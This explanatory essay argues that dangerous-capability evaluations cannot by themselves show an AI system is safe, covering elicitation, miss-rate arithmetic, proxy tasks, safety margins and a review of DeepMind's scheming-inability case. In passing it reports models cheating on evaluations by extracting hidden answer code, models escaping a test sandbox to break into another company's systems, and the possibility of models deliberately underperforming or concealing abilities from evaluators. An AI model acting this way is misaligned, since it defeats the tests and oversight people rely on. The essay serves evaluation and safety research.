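# Why dangerous-capability evaluations alone cannot establish that an AI system is safe

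## What do dangerous-capability evaluations test, and who warned about their limits?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform tasks that would enable serious harm. Most cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers. AI companies evaluate their own models before release. Outside groups also evaluate them, including METR (a non-profit, formerly ARC Evals), the start-up Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

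If a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators have fairly definite evidence that it can do that task. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting a negative result, in which the model does not show the capability. Since 2023, some of the people who build these tests have warned against concluding from such a result that the model lacks the capability, as a company would naturally like to do. They do not all mean the same thing by the warning.

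### From threat model to threshold

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who or what could use the system to cause a given harm, and by what steps. If the concern is that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, evaluators ask biologists what stops novices now. The answer may be a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a test aimed at one such obstacle a "bottleneck assessment". If the model cannot help a novice complete a laboratory protocol, the obstacle remains and the novice still cannot carry out the attack.

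Evaluators cannot run a real attack, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe or simplified substitute. In the most demanding tests the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate. Less demanding tests ask the model a set of biology questions, or compare its benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. Any proxy may not measure the right thing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine testing whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries by showing him only Yuan vases. His score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of forgery are alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*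 (2026) leaves open whether chemical and biological tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance on the task, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the prompt, supply tools, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), or add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it keep notes and act over many steps. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind says it seeks to "equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the test also covers the systems people are likely to build with the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and gives the company 50% on this point. Its reviewers saw the intention, but no argument that DeepMind's effort would match that of a real attacker.

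An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

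The last step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-run trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Evaluators can also leave a safety margin between the measured level and the dangerous one to allow for what the test missed. METR has published research meant to inform the size of this margin.

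Under most large developers' policies, a model that stays below a capability threshold does not need the safeguards that the threshold would trigger, so a negative result helps determine which safeguards the model gets. Negative results are also used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They support the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes a direct version of this argument, in which evaluators test the dangerous act, from an indirect version, in which they test for a skill that the act requires.

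### What it means to say that a model can do something

This claim depends heavily on the words "even if it tried". Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that a language model is an agent, and they spend most of their paper defining the word technically. Their definition separates capability from performance on one occasion. A model that gets the right answer once in fifty attempts does not reliably succeed, but one that fails because the prompt was garbled may well have the capability.

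The definition also separates capability from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. In a comment to the US standards institute NIST, Apollo Research defined propensity as the likelihood that a capability will present itself across different scenarios. A model that refuses every request for a phishing email may still be able to write excellent ones, so an evaluator who records the refusals as a lack of capability has measured propensity instead.

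Researchers differ on whether a capability belongs to the model alone or to the larger system that includes it. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training sets), and treat everything around it as background conditions. Apollo Research says evaluators should assess the whole system, including any tools and resources that people could realistically give it. On either view, the claim that a model or system cannot do something covers a large number of set-ups, and an evaluator tests only a few of them.

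### The 2023 study of autonomous replication

ARC Evals ran into this problem in an early study of AI agents, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The study examined "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this capability to the extent that it can, without human help, make money, use it to buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its strategy when one fails.

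The researchers built four simple agents by adding scaffolding to language models, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, which ranged from easy ones, such as finding a password in a file system, to hard ones, such as obtaining a real (and consenting) student's university login by phishing or fine-tuning another language model to handle longer texts. A human overseer checked that actions affecting the outside world were safe before allowing them, and in rare cases stopped an action and simulated its result.

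The overseers overrode refusals because they were measuring ability, not willingness. When a model wrote that it could not complete the task, they replaced that sentence with one stating a plan, and the model usually continued. In one phishing run they did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions.

The agents succeeded in only nine of the 48 runs. All four found the password. Three other tasks were each completed by at least one agent: making a phone call through an online service, listing the day's most-read BBC articles, and finding an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the remaining eight tasks. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site.

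Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they thought easier than autonomous replication, and they were fairly confident that any system capable of replicating in the wild could do most or all of them. Failure on the tasks is therefore indirect evidence that an agent lacks that capability. The researchers concluded that their agents were far from having it, and that casual users of these models, without access to fine-tuning, were highly unlikely to come close.

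The team wrote that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model" and could not rule out that near-future agents would be able to replicate. Later agents might run on larger models, and the team knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks improves smoothly with scale. It therefore thought the results gave poor assurance about a next generation trained with, say, 100 times the effective compute, unless somebody also tested the model partway through training. Fine-tuning or better scaffolding might also improve performance. Many of the failures were loops and invented facts, which can depend on how the scaffolding software presents a problem.

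Kinniment and colleagues had some evidence of their own about fine-tuning. One of their agents used a pre-release GPT-4, and another used the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks, although nobody had trained it for replication. They offer this only as a possible example, and they are right to be cautious, because fine-tuning was not the only difference. The pre-release agent also had a much shorter context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

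There are two warnings here. The first is that a test of today's model does not show what next year's model will do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models were quickly gaining the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. The second warning is that the tested model itself, with better scaffolding or some fine-tuning, might do what it failed to do in the test. This is more awkward for a company deciding on safeguards, because the model it tested is the one it will release. METR has continued to give this second warning. When it evaluated OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in 2024, it found that they did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

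### Apollo's two posts, and two versions of the claim

Apollo Research turned the caveat into a complaint about the whole field. In the first of two posts in 2024 it called for a "science of evals", on the ground that evaluation was still more an art than a science. Its evidence was mostly about prompts. Researchers had found that small changes of format could move some models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Google's Gemini Ultra had just set a record on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the help of a new prompting technique. Within days Microsoft had taken the record back for GPT-4 with another technique. GPT-4 itself was the same model as before. If a better prompt can overturn a ranking in a week, a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt. (Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the difficulty, since a little fine-tuning would remove much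 of the sensitivity to format. It is less clear that this would work for long tasks with many steps.)

The later post used the term "evals gap" for the difference between the evaluations that high-stakes decisions need and the evaluations that exist. Apollo wrote that the field had no principled way to say how hard an evaluator had tried, and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing. It compared this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to break, but users then break it within hours or days.

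Apollo Research was not quite consistent about how much a negative result shows. In its comment to NIST, it said that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In a footnote to its "evals gap" post, it acknowledged that absence of evidence is technically some evidence of absence, but said it should not count as conclusive unless the evaluators have tried everything or have other strong arguments. The footnote is right. If a model with the capability would be more likely to pass the test than a model without it, a failure must lower one's confidence that the capability is there, though how much is a separate question.

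The footnote amounts to the modest form of the claim, which is that negative results are weak evidence, or good evidence only under certain conditions, such as thorough elicitation. Most statements of the warning take this form. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability, which leaves open the possibility that better tests could be. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers assessed an argument that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly work against its developers. They accepted the model's failures as evidence that it lacked some of the skills it would need, but not as decisive evidence that it could not scheme in real deployments.

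The strong form of the claim is that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, can never give an upper bound on what it could do. Barnett and Thiergart came close to this position in 2024, and Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a version of it. Mahran describes an evaluator and a model by which inputs each can tell apart. Suppose the model can tell apart everything the evaluator can, and more. If it also has information on which inputs the evaluator can tell apart, it can answer as though it could distinguish only those, and its answers will not reveal the extra ability. A model that can distinguish less than the evaluator cannot fake the missing ability, because it will eventually be given two inputs that only the evaluator can tell apart, and it must answer both the same way. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for the model's ability to distinguish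 inputs, but never a maximum.

The theorem proves less than the slogan, though still quite a lot. It is about telling inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but is not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can work out which answer suits it, and it matters when the model has something to hide. Mahran therefore concludes only that, *without the model's cooperation*, behavioural evaluation cannot show that the model lacks an ability. For a model that conceals nothing, the unconditional claim is true only in the sense that no finite set of trials can rule out the ability appearing in some untried set-up, a limit that car crash tests share.

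If only the modest form of the claim is true, a company can gain confidence through better elicitation, and the debate is over how much elicitation is enough. If the model may be holding back, Mahran's result implies that new prompts and tools may not help at all. The evaluator then needs a better way to interpret the model's answers, or some reason to believe that it is cooperating.

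## Why does failing to find a capability not show that it is absent?

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do, even when it is not hiding its abilities. If a model passes without cheating or guessing from a short list of options, it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a success as conclusive. A failure may mean that the model lacks the capability, but it may also mean that the evaluator stopped after too few attempts, wrote a poor prompt, withheld a necessary tool, or chose a task that has little to do with the dangerous one. The score alone does not show which of these happened.

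### The miss rate

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability when the test has a higher miss rate, which is the probability that a model with the capability fails. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and the test has a miss rate of 40%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and 120 of those fail the test. Assuming none passes by luck, the 700 models without the capability also fail. After a failure, the chance that the model has the capability is 120 in 820, or about 15%. With a miss rate of 5%, only 15 capable models fail, and the chance drops to 15 in 715, or about 2%. With a miss rate of 95%, the chance is about 29%, so the failure is almost no evidence that the capability is absent. In general, if *p* is the initial probability and *m* the miss rate, Bayes' rule gives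 a probability of *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*) after a failure.

Evaluators rarely know the miss rate *m*. To measure it, they would have to run the test repeatedly on a model known to have the capability and count how often the test misses it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, calls such a model a "positive control" and writes that AI developers routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests catch them. For a capability that no model has yet shown, evaluators would have to use a stand-in. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case a miss rate measured on a cooperative model would be too low.

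Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how the chance of missing a dangerous capability might change as AI models improve. They place danger on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is e^(−*kd*), where *k* is the sensitivity and *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. With *k* = 1, the tests miss 37% of the time when a model is one unit past the threshold, and 5% of the time when it is three units past. The miss rate is therefore highest just after a model crosses the threshold, when a company most needs to know. A single scale of danger is a crude assumption, and Bova and colleagues concede that real tests will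 usually be hard to quantify accurately.

### Too few attempts

Evaluations miss some capabilities because they include too few attempts. Suppose a model fails a task in all 50 attempts. Its true success rate may be zero, but a model that succeeds 5.8% of the time also has a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. The evaluator can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 5.8%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail all 50 attempts 95% of the time, but over 1,000 attempts it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need 2,995 attempts without a success.

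Whether a success rate of 0.1% matters depends on whether the attacker can keep trying and can tell which attempt worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) distinguishes attacks that can start afresh after each failure from attacks that cannot. An attacker who is guessing the password behind a stolen hash can try as often as computing power allows, and knows at once when a guess is right. An attacker guessing at a login page may be locked out after a few failures. In biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, one good answer among a thousand may be useless.

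*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies standard statistical methods to negative results. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be worrying and tests whether the true rate is lower. Applying this test to published data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. The trials would have been too few even if the evaluators' prompts and tools were perfect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a procedure for stopping early once the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

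They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. An evaluator who tests 20 capabilities at 95% confidence should expect to wrongly clear one of them if the model shows all 20 at exactly the worrying rate. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 20. For a worrying rate of 0.1%, this raises the number of clean attempts required for each capability from 2,995 to about 6,000.

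Kaur uses similar arithmetic, counting harmful answers instead of completed tasks, to argue that benchmarks are not worthless. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight public test sets Kaur examined have more prompts than that. At a rate of 0.1%, a set of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time, and none of the eight sets is large enough to bring that chance below 5%.

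For very rare harms, no affordable test set is large enough. Kaur considers an evaluator who can afford 100,000 independent attempts and wants to know whether the harm rate is a given value or half that value. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no harm in any attempt cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower by less than half. Kaur does not say that any weapons category has a rate this low, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

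Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is less striking than it sounds, because a model with that rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one suggests that the rate is lower.

All of these numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is only 0.1, then 2,995 attempts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. More importantly, the bound applies only to the set-up that the evaluator used. Ten thousand attempts with a bad prompt give a very precise estimate for that prompt but don't show how well the model would do with a better one.

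### Poor tools and too little computation

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed how large this problem can be. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark required a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an input overwrite neighbouring memory. The model received the program's source code and had to give a single answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand's Project Naptime gave the same model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check on its answers. The model then scored 0.71 with one try and 1.00 with ten.

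They also reran Meta's original prompt, which allows a comparison between trying again and trying differently:

| Buffer-overflow score | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

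With the original prompt, extra tries earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the scores to level off around 0.50 however many tries they added. The four models looked equally incapable on the first try, and nobody could have guessed from those scores that two of them would solve nearly everything with better tools while GPT-3.5 Turbo would barely improve. The prompt partly held back Gemini 1.5 Flash because it did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence that said so raised the model's 20-try score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

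Barnett and Thiergart use the GPT-4 Turbo result to argue that evaluations cannot put an upper bound on capabilities. The example is real but extreme. On the benchmark's harder memory-corruption tasks, after Glazunov and Brand had removed an accidental shortcut, their tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 tries only from 0.32 to 0.55.

METR found a smaller effect in an experiment published in March 2024. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, mostly ordinary programming, research and reasoning problems. An agent built on the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 release raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then raised the success rate to 38% by adding better prompts and tools and having a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every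 step, but this second gain was not statistically significant.

In METR's experiment, testing only the raw model would have missed most of what it could do after OpenAI's further training. The result is mildly reassuring for a company that tests the finished model, however, because METR worked hard to improve that model and achieved a gain that might have been chance. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had only limited access for fine-tuning and OpenAI had probably optimised the model more for ordinary tasks than for dangerous ones, where gains may therefore be easier.

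Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones gain more from extra computation. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in March 2026, reports that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Such a run cost about $10 on average, which an attacker could easily afford.

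AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 14 hours. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low cap rules out the longest tasks first, and those may well be the most worrying.

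More computation raises scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than the usual published budgets. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of only 12 hard mathematics problems and on a broad test of expert knowledge. They rose by about one point or less on two software tests and a medical one. The software tests already had generous budgets, but the medical test had a small one, and all six models' scores levelled off within it.

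Better scaffolding does not always improve a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, with METR's general-purpose scaffolds, and neither tool did significantly better. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents in 2026 and found that the same change of scaffold could improve one model's performance and hurt another's. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

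An evaluator can check whether the score is still rising when the computation budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a minimum estimate of the system's capability. If it has levelled off, more of the same computation probably will not raise it, though a different tool might.

### Proxy tasks and threats nobody tested

Evaluators can elicit a model's best performance and still test the wrong task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, used as a proxy for helping an amateur build a bioweapon. Failing the test is strong evidence that a model can't give that help only if a model that could would almost certainly pass. The ARC Evals team made this assumption about its own tasks in 2023.

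Batalis (2026) warns in *What Did We Actually Measure?* against reading too much into high scores, because many people who cannot name the capital of Laos will pick out Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. For a negative result, the multiple-choice question is the better test, because a model that cannot pick out Vientiane is very unlikely to name it unaided. A negative result is harder to interpret when the test measures a different skill from the one that matters. In Batalis's other example, some biology tests ask a model to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, while the real concern is whether it can help a user fix a failed experiment. These skills overlap, but a model might be poor at the first and still useful for the second.

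Some evaluators break a dangerous task into component skills and test each one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which narrowly fails every component may still learn what it lacks from material in the prompt. An attacker could supply a textbook or a worked example that the evaluator left out.

Evaluators also test only for threats that somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices biological threats no human expert has considered. Fine-tuning helps little here because nobody has examples of an unknown attack to train on. If no test covers a capability, the miss rate is 100%, so by Bayes' rule, passing the tests doesn't change the probability that the model has it.

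### Changes after the test

A negative result also becomes less reliable over time, because users and attackers keep changing the system around the model and sometimes the model itself. Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. They let an open model train on its own successful attempts, rewrite its prompts and revise its workflow, without help from people or stronger models. Its performance on hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can be improved with little computing than that the improved agent was dangerous.

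In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand wrote that tools like Project Naptime needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect daily security work. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that by early October Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Companies can repeat their evaluations, but not constantly, and *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large safety margin partly because later improvements are so hard to rule out.

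### Why a model without the tested capabilities may still be unsafe

Suppose evaluators overcame all of these problems and proved that a model could not help build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. To conclude that the model is safe, they would still need to rule out other kinds of serious harm. A model that gives bad medical advice to millions of people does harm because it is less capable than its users believe. A model with access to a company's files can delete them without any rare skill.

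A capability test also does not establish what a model will do with the abilities it has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as a separate question and describes a case from July 2026. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Proof that those models could not help anyone build a biological weapon would have had no bearing on the break-in.

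## Can negative results still support a safety case?

People rely on crash tests even though the tests do not prove that a car will protect its passengers in every collision, and a developer can defend capability evaluations in the same way. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, and engineers in other fields do not have to supply proof either. Under the standard in *Safety Cases*, the developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%.

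### Probability instead of proof

Some evaluators want to forecast a range for a model's future score, because they have given up hope of guaranteeing that no future prompt or tool will draw out a capability. They would measure how the score rises with the money and labour spent on elicitation, then extrapolate to, say, a determined group that spends $1 million on improving the model four years from now. If the top of the 95% range crossed the capability threshold, the model would get stronger safeguards, even if the central estimate was well below the threshold.

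Critics doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can support a forecast range for its dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows whether these capabilities rise predictably with elicitation effort, and without a reliable curve the forecast is only expert intuition expressed as a percentage. Defenders reply that more data will settle the question. Irregular curves would themselves be a reason for caution.

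Even forecasts of overall AI progress can look wrong within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January prediction that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, considered the prediction much too conservative. That prediction could draw on years of data about how quickly new models improve. There is much less data on how far people could improve a particular model after its release, which a safety case needs to forecast.

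### Outdoing the attacker

A safety case about misuse may only need to cover what likely attackers could do with a model, so negative results can support it if the testers, or "red team", are better at causing harm with the model than those attackers. Suppose a company worries about lone terrorists and hires 100 full-time contractors to attempt safe proxy tasks for an attack. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the attackers probably will too. If outside researchers later publish better methods, the contractors can read the same papers and repeat the test.

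This argument is strong because it replaces an open-ended question about the model with a comparison of labour and skill, which is easier to estimate. However, it requires a large effort. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR was studying the model's effect on AI research rather than misuse, but a test of that size could not stand in for months of work by determined attackers. Apollo Research's comparison with jailbreaks is another reason for caution, since users quickly break models from companies that presumably employ competent testers.

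The comparison also holds only while conditions stay fixed. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat its tests when methods improve, and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Once the company publishes the model's parameters, or weights, it can't withdraw the model, and attackers can fine-tune their copies and use any technique invented later. The red team would then have to outdo all future researchers, which no team can do.

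Comparing staff is less useful when the model itself might cause the harm. Testers need to know what the model could do at its best, including by methods that no human would choose. They can fine-tune it on some tasks and test it on others, but this works only if whatever limits the model on the test also limits it in training, and if the training rewards the model's best work. Training on human demonstrations may not reward the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from METR, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that learned to imitate the experts might well do worse.

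Evaluators can also look for signs that a model is trying to perform well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Mahran's theorem allows for this kind of evidence, which gives a reason to believe that the model cooperated. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

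### Sorting a model's failures

Evaluators can narrow the elicitation gap with better methods, without doing all of an attacker's work in advance. In its elicitation guidelines, METR recommends improving an agent on practice tasks, running it on a separate test set, and then examining why it failed.

Some failures are "spurious", as when the model refuses, a tool crashes, or the agent submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of computation left. A small fix would remove such a failure on almost any task, so the evaluator should correct it and continue, or count the run as a success. ARC Evals did something similar in 2023 when it replaced a model's refusals with plans.

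A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to remove these failures on the practice tasks but accept any that remain during the test. In a "trade-off", an easy fix for one task may worsen performance on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of computation, but telling it to hurry may lead to more mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct trade-offs during the test or reduce them as much as possible on the practice tasks and accept the rest.

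At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. This would give outsiders a record of how hard the evaluators tried, something Apollo complained the field lacked.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as expected. The scheme also has a gap, because METR classes a failure as real if it can only be fixed with a tool that would take a lot of labour to build, and a patient attacker might build that tool. The safety margin has to cover that possibility.

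### How long a safety margin lasts

*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments highly on two of its three scales. Developers can make them now, and if a system falls far short of being dangerous, these arguments could show on their own that the risk of catastrophe is below an acceptable level. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, is an example, because no plausible improvement in prompts or tools would make it dangerous. The paper gives inability arguments its lowest rating on the third scale, which measures whether an argument still works for very powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to support itself financially and copy itself across the internet. Clymer and his co-authors therefore expected developers to rely on inability first, then on measures that restrict the system, and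 later on evidence that the system behaves well.

METR's findings from November 2026 fit this prediction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could still argue that its model lacks the judgement for some dangerous projects, but that argument would rely on the skills evaluators find hardest to measure.

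Time horizons have become hard to measure even for software tasks. METR (2026) wrote in January that the newest models could already complete most of the tasks in its suite. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give little indication of how much more it can do. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had decided that a time horizon of 60 hours was dangerous, the central estimate would suggest a fivefold margin, but the interval would include the dangerous level. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, going from 12 hours to 66 would take about ten months.

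The interval may be too narrow, because it treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how far a given model is from a threshold, and a safety margin depends on that distance.

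Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. An evaluator must pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, and the tasks may become too easy for the models within a year.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. If so, a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of either.

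*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the two sides otherwise had little contact. The reviewers praised the argument for its clarity and for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model was aligned. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

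The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to a narrow claim, that the model does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks. The tests gave only weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model lacks the abilities it would need in real deployment. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers considered only two of the five stealth tests informative. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, which hardly suggests that they lack the ability. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself in a single session, while a deployed system might have tools, a memory, and information that builds up over many sessions.

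"Moderate" and "weak" are the reviewers' own judgements. They chose not to give numbers, which would have been highly subjective. But their reasons are specific enough to check, and DeepMind had already acknowledged several of them: its tests might be too hard or too specific, it had few human results for comparison, and better scaffolding might change the outcome. DeepMind still expected the argument to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that it neither estimated the size of these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

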